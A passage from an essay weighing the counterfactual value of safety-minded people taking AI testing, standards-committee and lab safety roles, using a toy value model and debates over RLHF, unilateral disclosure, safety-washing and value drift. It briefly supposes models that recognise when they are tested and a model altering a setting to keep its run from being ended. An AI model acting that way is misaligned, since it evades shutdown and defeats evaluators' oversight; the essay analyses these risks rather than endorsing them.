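If a candidate turns down the US directorship in late 2026, Raman may continue to run the office alongside all of NIST. A vacant government post rarely means that nothing gets done, because an acting head makes the decisions that can't wait. But Raman may have too little time to question those decisions closely. The White House could also make some of the director's decisions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says that the administration planned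 to move three senior officials from the office to the White House in October. If so, the candidate's advantage depends partly on the people who would supervise them, whatever Raman thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Should officials be neutral about the danger?

The objection to choosing officials for their concern about catastrophe is that a testing agency depends on other people believing its results. Readers will trust a report that a model is dangerous only if they think the same staff would have called it safe had the tests come out differently. Companies submit models to the US office voluntarily, so they can stop if they think its staff have prejudged the results. An agency also has to work for successive governments, and a new government has a reason to replace staff who were hired because they shared the previous one's views.

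Connections between officials and companies or funders add to the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a top technology adviser to Biden had hired staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Kelly's later move to Anthropic may have contributed to the Trump team's hostility toward the company. Such connections make it easier for a company or a minister to dismiss a test result, even though they don't show that the result was wrong.

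Lost credibility would reduce the value of everything the office does, including the work that any director would have ordered. Suppose officials and companies discount a candidate's findings by a fifth because the candidate is a known campaigner. In the model, this has the same effect as making the candidate a fifth less competent. The candidate is still worth much more than an indifferent replacement, but slightly less than somebody who cares almost as much and attracts no suspicion. A reputation for strong views is therefore most damaging when the appointing authority could have found a less outspoken person who shares them.

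The counterargument is that the institute's mandate already includes severe risks. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden had asked the institute, by executive order, to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was extremely qualified to do so. A director who thinks these dangers are imaginary is unlikely to assign the best staff to them or notice when a test is too easy. On this view, taking the risks seriously is part of doing the job competently, as it is for a nuclear plant inspector.

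Kaushik also sympathised with the NIST scientists. He said the agency had always done careful measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks, which was new to it. He hoped the Secretary would reconsider any appointment that made its best scientists leave. The model has no separate term for such departures, but they could easily outweigh the benefit of appointing someone modestly more concerned about safety.

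The Trump administration narrowed the mandate but kept severe risks in it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the renamed office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Kaushik's argument therefore still applies to weapons and hacking. It is weaker for loss of human control, which the statement doesn't name and a sceptical superior could call undemonstrated. An official who spent most of the budget on that danger would be pursuing a personal priority, even if the concern were well founded.

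An official's concern for safety conflicts less with neutrality if the office fixes its tests and thresholds before it sees a model's results. The official can then argue openly for including a difficult biological test but cannot reinterpret the score, so the office gives up some discretion to gain credibility. Fixed rules would also restrain an official who wanted to please the industry. This matters because excluding people who hold a view can damage trust as much as favoring them. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead the office to mute its findings in deference to technology companies. Others thought it might bring the office more prominence and money.

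### How experts get a seat on a standards committee

Standards bodies choose people in a less centralised way. The main international committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies. An expert normally joins a national committee on AI, and the national body then nominates them to one of the working groups that write the standards. ISO doesn't pay these experts. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, and experts without a sponsor have to find a grant or use their own savings.

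Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. It was set up in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If a company follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so one sentence in a standard can affect what thousands of products have to do.

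NIST also writes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Outsiders comment on drafts, but NIST's employees write the text and decide which comments to accept, so an employee there has more control over wording than a committee member does, within limits that the Commerce Department sets. In a 2025 statement, the department told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. A NIST employee who wanted strict international requirements might have to argue for them inside the US government first.

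ISO committees work by consensus, which means that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial issue, though unanimity isn't required. Working group members speak as individual experts, but national bodies cast the formal votes. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft, so an expert who wants to block one must first persuade their own national committee and several others.

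A single expert has more influence earlier, when the text is still rough. The project's editor turns comments into wording, so a comment with a usable replacement sentence is easier to accept than a general complaint. Deadlines probably increase this advantage. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a new calendar, presented at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen, that sets strict time limits for resolving comments, although its dates may change as the work progresses.

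Small changes in wording can matter because, in an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A delegate might propose that a developer shall report every run of a test for dangerous abilities, including those the model failed. That rule would expose a release-testing lead who repeats a test until the model passes. A delegate from a company that dislikes the rule could ask for "should", and the group might accept the weaker word to keep to its timetable.

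A change adopted by one committee can also spread to other standards bodies. ETUC's June 2025 newsletter lists 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published, most of which came from ISO and IEC. But anyone from a member country can comment on a draft during JTC 21's public enquiries, even without belonging to a national standards body. If the candidate could get the same change adopted by commenting, having a committee seat adds little. The seat adds most when the candidate has to be present to defend the change against objections.

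### Who sits on the committees

The best-known figures on members' affiliations come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the committees are heavily skewed toward the technology industry. Of the 143 JTC 21 members in its sample, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The group's researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that it was deeply problematic for the European Commission to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body.

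The sample covers less than half of a committee with more than 300 experts. If the total were exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 26% and 79%, depending on who the experts outside the sample were. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme. But the sample may overstate the share of business delegates, because their employers sometimes advertise the work, as an Oracle executive did on LinkedIn, which could make them easier to identify.

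Outsiders can't easily check this because the committee doesn't publish a list of participants, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about in questions to the Commission. *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a written reply, defended the process by citing World Trade Organization principles and a mandatory code of conduct. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a complainant formally asked the Commission in May 2025 for documents on the experts' affiliations.

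Even a full list would reveal little about how much delegates care about safety. Corporate Europe Observatory is mainly concerned about fundamental rights, fairness and bias. A delegate from a digital rights group may share those priorities and have no interest in catastrophic risk, while an engineer from a frontier AI company may think about it constantly. But the engineer usually needs a manager's approval to spend time on the committee, and probably has less freedom to support a requirement that would delay the company's products. Affiliation is therefore better evidence of how freely a delegate can act than of what the delegate cares about.

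### The unfilled seat

Many organisations that might send a delegate concerned about safety don't send anyone to standards meetings. According to ITU's 2025 report, civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to take part, while staff of large technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. A standard often takes 18 to 36 months, and a volunteer has to find time for meetings throughout. If the candidate declines, their place may stay empty.

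Working groups can also usually add an expert without removing one, so the candidate displaces nobody. In the model, suppose a delegate's routine work (b) is worth 2 and their discretion (d) is worth 8. With competence 1 and motivation 0.8, the candidate is worth 8.4. Any rival has competence 0.95, as before.

| What happens to the seat without the candidate | Value | Candidate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
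| A delegate who cares almost as much takes it | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| It stays empty | 0 | 8.4 |
| An indifferent delegate takes it | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| A delegate who weakens the text takes it | −2.7 | 11.1 |

The candidate's advantage is larger over an empty seat than over an indifferent delegate, because even an indifferent delegate would do some useful routine work. If there is a 60% chance that the seat would otherwise stay empty, and any delegate who did fill it would be equally likely to be caring or indifferent, the candidate's expected advantage is 6.6. If someone else were certain to fill the seat, with the same even chance of being caring or indifferent, it would be 3.8. When the seat is likely to stay empty, the candidate also has less need to guess at a rival's motives, which removes one source of the flattering errors described earlier.

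If the candidate is absent, other delegates will still write the text, and the zero stands for whatever they would produce. If twenty of them already intend to propose the same safeguards, the candidate's 8.4 is far too high, for the same reason that a thirty-first concerned employee adds little to a company.

Because nobody is displaced, most of these cases depend on the opportunity cost. Suppose the committee takes a fifth of the candidate's working time, and full-time research would have been worth 12. The candidate gives up research worth 2.4, and filling an empty seat has a net gain of 6.0. If the candidate can influence only a few sentences and d is 1, the committee work is worth 2.8 and the net gain falls to 0.4, which a couple of extra trips could cancel out.

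The calculation changes for someone whose employer sends them. If they refuse, a large company that wants influence over a standard will probably send another employee with the same instructions. The comparison is then between two delegates who may both have little discretion. For a candidate who would need a grant, the impact also depends on what the funder would otherwise do with the money, because paying for a different delegate could fill the same gap. The national standards body can often tell the candidate whether anyone else has offered to cover the subject.

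## Caring about the risk and judging it well

A delegate who fills an empty seat on a standards committee does good only by arguing for wording that reduces catastrophic risk. So far, m has stood for both safety motivation and judgment, so it cannot represent someone who cares a lot about safety but often picks the wrong option.

### Choosing correctly 60% of the time

Suppose every free choice in a job has one option that lowers the risk and another that raises it by the same amount. If the holder picks the helpful option in a share q of these choices, then m = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The candidate's m of 0.8 therefore corresponds to picking the helpful option 90% of the time. For someone who cares just as much but is right only 60% of the time, m is 0.2, and their value in the high-discretion safety role falls from 26 to 14.

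A replacement hire who is indifferent to catastrophe may still do better than a coin toss by following sound professional rules. A testing lead can fix the settings before seeing any results, report every failed run and ask a colleague to check a surprising score. People do these things to avoid bad data and embarrassment, but they would also have stopped the lead who reran a test until the model passed. The replacement in the table has a competence of 0.95, as before.

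| How often the rules lead to the helpful option | Replacement's value | Advantage of a candidate who is right 90% of the time | Advantage of a candidate who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 55% | 11.4 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 17.1 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

When the rules work as well as the candidate's own judgment, the candidate's only advantage over the replacement is being slightly more competent. When the rules work better, the candidate makes things worse by taking the job. Caring more about safety wouldn't help, and it could do harm if it made the candidate more willing to depart from the rules.

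A success rate can fall below 50% because one mistaken belief can decide a whole series of choices. A lead who thinks a model is safe if it refuses dangerous requests during testing might approve every model that has learned to recognise when it is being tested. In research, a mistaken belief about what helps can misdirect years of work.

### The dispute over human-feedback training

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a mistake of this kind. In RLHF, developers train a second model to predict how people will rate the main model's responses, then train the main model to get high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the US testing agency, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

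Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model on people's evaluations of its actions. He expected problems when people couldn't tell whether an action was good, but he wanted to get a basic version working first. That version would show where the method failed in practice and provide components for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

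He accepted that the work had sped up AI. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate progress, though not the top ten. He thought he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

One critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. The critic thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought other factors mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many people to use, and people hadn't noticed how much earlier models had improved. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic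 estimated closer to eight to sixteen.

They also disagreed about the technical evidence. OpenAI had released two similar models and trained only the later one with RLHF. Christiano thought the later one was modestly better. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early search chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and which the critic considered too badly behaved to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models could also have differed in their data.

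One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral if other people would have developed it anyway, and harmful otherwise. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has effects even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was confident that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. The first critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial products. If so, the people most likely to do the work in Christiano's place were also concerned about safety and could have made the same mistake.

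Christiano conceded one misjudgment. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. RLHF was valuable partly as a step toward those methods, so he could have worked on something else first. He thought the stronger charge against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped train language models at all. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes that charge, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. It names Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as part of a small group whose work enabled OpenAI to release ChatGPT.

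The criticism has since broadened to alignment work in general. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that much of this work is well intentioned but speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever uses it, so a model that reliably obeys its user could still be catastrophic. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will see more benefit in the same research. A commenter on *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* suggests that the underlying disagreement may be about how AI would cause a disaster, and that agreeing on this might end the dispute over RLHF.

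*OpenAI mojo*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, argues that if safety research has advanced capabilities as often as critics say, companies that drive out their safety researchers are sabotaging themselves. By the same logic, an indifferent replacement who got little done might be safer than a brilliant one who cared.

The dispute remains unresolved because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the early work on RLHF. Both sides cared about catastrophic risk and knew the technology well, yet they disagreed about whether that work had done good or harm. A candidate for a similar research post therefore needs an argument that the specific project addresses an important way AI could go wrong. Christiano himself set this test for further work on RLHF.

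### Acting alone on a noisy estimate

Judgment can also fail when everyone's estimate is reasonable on its own. Suppose several employees of a frontier AI company learn how a model helped a tester design a dangerous virus. Publishing the details would warn officials but might help attackers do the same. Each employee wants to do what is best for the world, and any one of them can publish.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group like this will act too often. Say that publishing is in fact harmful, with a value of −1, and that each person's estimate of its value contains an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single employee then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good. If p is that chance and N is the number of employees, the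 chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This comes to 29% for two employees, about 50% for four and 82% for ten. The person with the most favourable estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is usually too high, even though no one is selfish or biased.

Now suppose three such employees already work there, and the candidate would be the fourth. An indifferent replacement would never publish anything. Hiring the candidate raises the chance of a harmful disclosure from 40% to 50%. If publishing had a value of +1 instead, there would already be a 99.6% chance that at least one of the three would publish, so the candidate would add less than half a percentage point. When several concerned colleagues already work there, one more person acting alone mostly adds to the chance of a mistake.

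The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If four people can each block a beneficial release (value +1), at least one of them will block it about half the time. In most jobs a superior can reverse a bad decision, so the problem is worst for leaks and publications, which nobody can undo.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Before acting, these people can share their reasoning with each other, or they can follow a majority vote or an existing rule even if they privately disagree. Someone who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one of the paper's examples, where the true value is uncertain, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimate of 1 instead of zero.

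*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse applies to people who naively follow their own impression. A rational employee would notice that their choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others think publishing would be harmful. In the essay's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of reading the situation correctly, and a mistake in either direction is equally bad. At equilibrium, a person who thinks publishing would help should publish only about 15% of the time. A group of naive employees would then release harmful information 99% of the time, compared with about 43% for a rational group. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to colleagues helps far more than clever reasoning alone.

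All of this assumes that the colleagues care about the common good and have considered the question. If ten safety researchers have seen the same test result and stayed silent, that is good evidence that publishing would be a mistake, whereas ten indifferent colleagues may be silent because they haven't thought about it. A large motivation gap therefore gives a candidate more reason to trust their own alarm, but leaves fewer colleagues who could correct it.

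Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias toward it did some good. In an AI company, loyalty, valuable shares and fear of dismissal also discourage people from speaking out, so an employee there could easily err toward silence.

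### Lending credibility to a company that does not change

A safety researcher could judge every technical question well and still do harm by making the employer look more careful than it is. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, called this "safety-washing" and gave it as one of four reasons to avoid such work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. He also argued that safety research can't catch up with models that are rapidly growing more complex, that its results help build commercial products, and that competition pushes companies to move staff to work they didn't join to do.

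Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the difficulty of catching up and the pressure of competition make these jobs less attractive but can't by themselves make them harmful. He agreed that safety-washing could make them harmful, but doubted that its effect was large enough. Remmelt argued that outsiders restrict a company only when they think its products are unsafe, so if safety staff improve the company's image much more than its models, they delay the restrictions that would work. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this would follow, but was much less sure that safety staff improve the image much more than the models. He said that investors and regulators can rarely tell whether a safety team has good researchers, and that a team that monitors dangerous capabilities well might make the company look less safe. Remmelt called the point about investors and regulators fair and said he would think about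 it.

Derek Shiller asked whether critics would prefer that nobody at these companies work on safety, or that the companies fill the posts with less capable or less worried people. Remmelt answered that he would welcome staff who narrowed what the models were for, as makers of other machines do. He would rather the companies left nearly ceremonial posts unfilled and openly admitted their recklessness, though he didn't expect this to happen. His reply didn't directly address hiring less worried people, but in a separate comment he wrote that he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join.

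Shiller thought that even a ceremonial post could be worth taking, because its holder would know what was happening inside, could influence capabilities researchers over lunch, and would be in place if the company's politics changed. They could also expose reckless behaviour. Remmelt considered this last point the most important, and said that if employees really did blow the whistle on current malpractice, he would have some hope that having safety researchers there did more good than harm.

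The model helps to separate the two questions in this exchange. Suppose filling the high-discretion safety role with anyone gives outsiders false confidence that does 30 units of harm, and the candidate's good reputation raises this to 32. The candidate's total is then 26 − 32 = −6, and the indifferent replacement's is 9.5 − 30 = −20.5. Both do net harm, so the world would be better off with the post empty, but if someone is certain to fill it, the candidate is still better than the replacement by 14.5 units. The replacement would be the better hire only if the false confidence created by the candidate did over 16.5 units more harm than that created by the replacement. That is implausible for a junior researcher whom no regulator has heard of, but quite possible for a famous one whose name appears in the company's announcements. Remmelt's argument is therefore stronger as a case against the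 posts themselves, or for many people refusing them together, than as advice to one little-known applicant.

### Whether the job suits most people who care

In 2024 a writer on the EA Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, which then listed only the company's security and direct safety jobs. The writer argued that doing good at OpenAI requires a specific plan for dealing with the company, the ability to keep one's own view under social pressure, and the skill to tell research that reduces long-term danger from research that mostly improves products. The writer doubted that even someone in the top 1% of the effective altruism movement would be good enough at this. The writer didn't claim that nobody should work there, but thought that people with those abilities usually know former employees and don't need a job advertisement.

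Another commenter gave the usual reply that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was surely better to fill them with people who cared about safety. The writer answered that caring about the world was not enough, and that several safety-minded employees had already left because they found it hard to be useful. The writer added that OpenAI was good at directing able people into capabilities work, where being slightly better than the next applicant does more harm.

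The writer estimated how rare the necessary skill is from personal impression, and the departures don't show what would have happened if those people had never joined. But the writer does identify a selection problem. A job board reaches people in proportion to how much they care and how eagerly they look for work. It can't easily select those who will recognise when their own project has stopped helping, and the pressures of the job can distort their judgment further after they join.

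### Noticing what a competent outsider would miss

Someone who has read widely about AI risk may still notice dangers that an able newcomer overlooks. One idea from that literature is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being shut down. Suppose a model changes a setting during a test that would have ended its run. A competent engineer might fix the setting and move on, but a lead who knows the idea would check whether the model does the same thing in other tasks, and whether it behaves differently when nothing in the test suggests anyone is watching.

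A survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, offers some support for a link between this knowledge and concern (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People more familiar with it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

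These figures can't show that learning the concepts makes people more concerned, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Field also gave participants short texts, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and found no clear change in their opinions. About 10% of the people he contacted replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship. These researchers may have learned the vocabulary and become worried at the same time.

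The survey also doesn't measure judgment. Participants rated their own familiarity with the ideas, and nobody tested whether they could use them to spot a dangerous model. More concerned participants aren't necessarily more accurate, because experts don't know how large the risk is. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, which a release-testing lead needs to tell a real warning from a faulty test. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so an expert who doesn't know the terms may still be willing to listen to a colleague who does.

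The benefit could be large if the knowledge improves decisions. In the high-discretion role, a candidate's value rises from 14 to 18 if reading raises their share of helpful choices from 60% to 70%. The same candidate would have to get 29% more work done to gain as much through competence alone.

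## Whether the motivation lasts in the job

A candidate who can recognise a warning may be less willing to act on it after three years at a company, or may no longer work there. An indifferent replacement hire may have started to care about safety by then. The calculations so far held both people's safety motivation fixed, which is more reasonable for a single release decision than for several years of work.

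### Shares, colleagues and public speech

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI systems seeking power, left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* discusses how the job might change what he thinks or does. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also believed that he worried much more about losing control of AI than the typical person at Anthropic did, a motivation gap that could shrink in the job.

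The pay includes shares, so an employee who persuades the company to delay a product may reduce the value of their own shares. Carlsmith planned to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares fall, but he accepted that some risk remained. One reader replied that anyone who evaluates Claude should make sure they won't lose a huge sum by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but pointed out that an employee without shares can still fear for their salary. He decided to accept the shares for now because he valued what he could donate, his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work, and he planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

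Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought their shares accounted for a tiny part of the pressure on their judgment. They felt more affected by their social surroundings, a stable and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of knowing things outsiders don't. When they argued inside the company for something commercially costly, they didn't notice the shares affecting their thinking. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it's absent.

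A third commenter accepted that colleagues' beliefs may distort judgment more than shares do, but concluded that employees should both refuse the shares and plan explicitly for how to deal with their colleagues' influence. This seems right, since a larger bias is no reason to keep a smaller one that is easier to remove. None of the participants had measured either effect. Shares might even help in an internal argument, because an employee who asks for a delay can point out that it will cost them money too.

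It is harder to say whether all safety staff should refuse shares. Carlsmith noted that if they took large pay cuts while other staff didn't, capabilities roles would become more attractive to researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money. Refusing shares would reduce the candidate's conflict of interest, but the next person in line for a safety role might be worse. A company could avoid the pay cut by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

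To limit his colleagues' influence, Carlsmith relied on having published his main views before he joined, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with them. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of other Anthropic staff, because he might learn something that justified the change. In the model, someone who worries less because of good new evidence has improved their judgment, but someone who does so because worrying is awkward around colleagues has lost safety motivation. People find it hard to tell which has happened to them. A candidate could ask whether the evidence that changed their mind would also persuade an informed friend who works elsewhere.

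Carlsmith negotiated limits on his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write about other AI topics without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit his writing, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. For a candidate whose public writing is influential, these limits matter mostly because they can reduce the good the candidate does outside the company, even if the candidate's conduct inside it never changes.

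### Burnout and corruption

In 2013, MacAskill considered similar worries about people who take lucrative jobs so that they can donate. Some might hate the work, burn out and quit, which he expected to be most common among people who feel the job violates their integrity. Others might stay but adopt the more selfish outlook of their wealthy colleagues and keep the money.

He replied that people could reduce the risk of burnout by joining a community of like-minded people, or by spending holidays visiting the projects they fund. They could guard against corruption by announcing their intentions so widely that changing their minds would be embarrassing, or by signing a deed that legally bound them to give. They could also try the career for a year or two to find out how serious the risks were, since going back to charity work would be fairly easy.

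These remedies work less well for a release-testing lead. A deed can specify a share of a salary, but it can't commit a person to interpret a borderline test score honestly three years later. A public declaration is also harder to enforce, because friends can't see the score. Having friends who share the candidate's concern works better in this job, and so does a trial period. Carlsmith said he went to Anthropic partly to get more direct information.

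Burnout may be most likely where the candidate's advantage over the replacement hire looks largest. At a company that is careless about safety, a candidate who cares a lot about it will lose more arguments and have fewer sympathetic colleagues, so they may leave sooner than they would leave a careful company. An estimate based on how much more the candidate cares than the replacement on the first day would not account for this.

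### Values before and after starting work

Researchers have measured how people's values change when they start work, mostly in public services. Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed the same Danish physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. The students' public service motivation, meaning the wish to help others and serve the public interest through one's work, fell markedly after they started, though less in public organisations than in private ones. Students who had more of this motivation before they started work were no more likely to take a public job.

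Kjeldsen explained in her dissertation that studying one profession keeps training and daily tasks much the same in both sectors. The government also subsidises most physiotherapy in Denmark, whoever provides it. So the smaller fall in the public sector is probably due partly to the employer, although people who chose public jobs could have differed in other ways. She left one to two years between the surveys because earlier research suggested that the first year matters most. Drawing on that research, she noted that newcomers whose values clash with their organisation's can relieve the discomfort by changing their values or by leaving.

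Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2022), in *Public service motivation and sectoral employment in Russia*, found no such fall. They followed 387 students from an elite Moscow university into a wide range of jobs, and motivation rose at about the same rate in both sectors over the first one to three years. They also described a study of AmeriCorps, a US national service programme, in which important parts of participants' motivation rose during their service compared with a control group. Participants' motivation then declined over the next seven years, but more slowly than that of people who hadn't taken part.

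Starting work therefore doesn't affect everyone's values in the same way. A small study of new veterinary inspectors in the Netherlands, *Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation*, linked the loss of motivation to unclear expectations about the job rather than to a general shock. If the same is true at AI companies, candidates who ask before joining how the company treats unwelcome recommendations may be less likely to become disillusioned.

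All this research relies on people's own reports of a general wish to serve the public, and most of the participants were young. It also measures changes in individuals, whereas counterfactual impact depends on the gap between the candidate and the replacement. If starting work lowers both people's motivation equally, the job is done worse but the candidate's advantage is unchanged. The gap shrinks if the candidate loses more, which is likely when the replacement is indifferent and so has little motivation to lose.

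### People who leave effective altruism

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie classified effective altruists he knew by how much effort they put into doing good. Sixteen were doing the equivalent of giving away half their income, and 22 the equivalent of giving a tenth. Five years later, nine of the 16 and eight of the 22 were still at about the same level. Most of those who changed had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so a candidate's confidence that their values will last is weak evidence that they will. Many changed after moving from university to work, changing cities, marrying or having children.

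In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) reviewed Savoie's figures and several other samples. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work that its members commonly consider high-impact. By this stricter definition, only about two of Savoie's 16 most dedicated people had left, because most of the others had moved down to the equivalent of a tenth. The table shows the other groups in which Todd could check individual names.

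| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff and volunteers, Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 years | 0% |
| Largest career changes recorded by 80,000 Hours | about 27 | about 2 years | 0% |

Todd estimated that about 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated people would reduce their involvement within five years, compared with 40% of people whose main link was a pledge to donate. At a steady rate, that would be about 2% and 10% a year. He expected the rate to fall over time, and warned that the movement was young and hadn't yet been through a major public scandal.

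These figures may understate the risk that a candidate at an AI company will lose their concern for safety. Todd thought friends and colleagues in the movement were the strongest protection against dropping out, and 20 of the 24 speakers were working at effective altruist organisations. A concerned employee in a product team has much less of that support. Todd's method would also count someone as still involved if they kept a job with "safety" in its title and went to the same social events, but stopped objecting to dangerous releases. On the other hand, a person can leave the movement and remain just as careful at work.

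### When the replacement comes to care

Colleagues can also influence an indifferent hire. At a company where many people worry about catastrophic risk, he would hear about it most days, read reports of models misbehaving and perhaps have to investigate an incident himself. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). An indifferent engineer might ignore a warning from a campaigner but find it harder to ignore one from a respected colleague.

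*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement, and that company chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. If such publicity changes what an indifferent person believes, he could keep making better choices long after the publicity fades.

The gap can therefore narrow either because the candidate's motivation falls or because the replacement's rises. Suppose the candidate and an indifferent replacement are equally competent in the high-discretion safety role, and are initially worth 26 and 10. If the candidate's motivation falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the candidate's value drops to 14. If the replacement's motivation instead rises from 0 to 0.6, the replacement's value rises to 22. The candidate's advantage is 4 in both cases. But in the first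 case, the company has a safety lead who rarely resists a launch and whom outsiders may still trust because of the lead's earlier views. In the second, either person would do the job well, so little would be lost if the candidate left for other work.

Which of these happens probably depends on the company. Most colleagues at a careful company would tend to make the indifferent hire more concerned about safety, while those at a careless one would tend to make the candidate less concerned.

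### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

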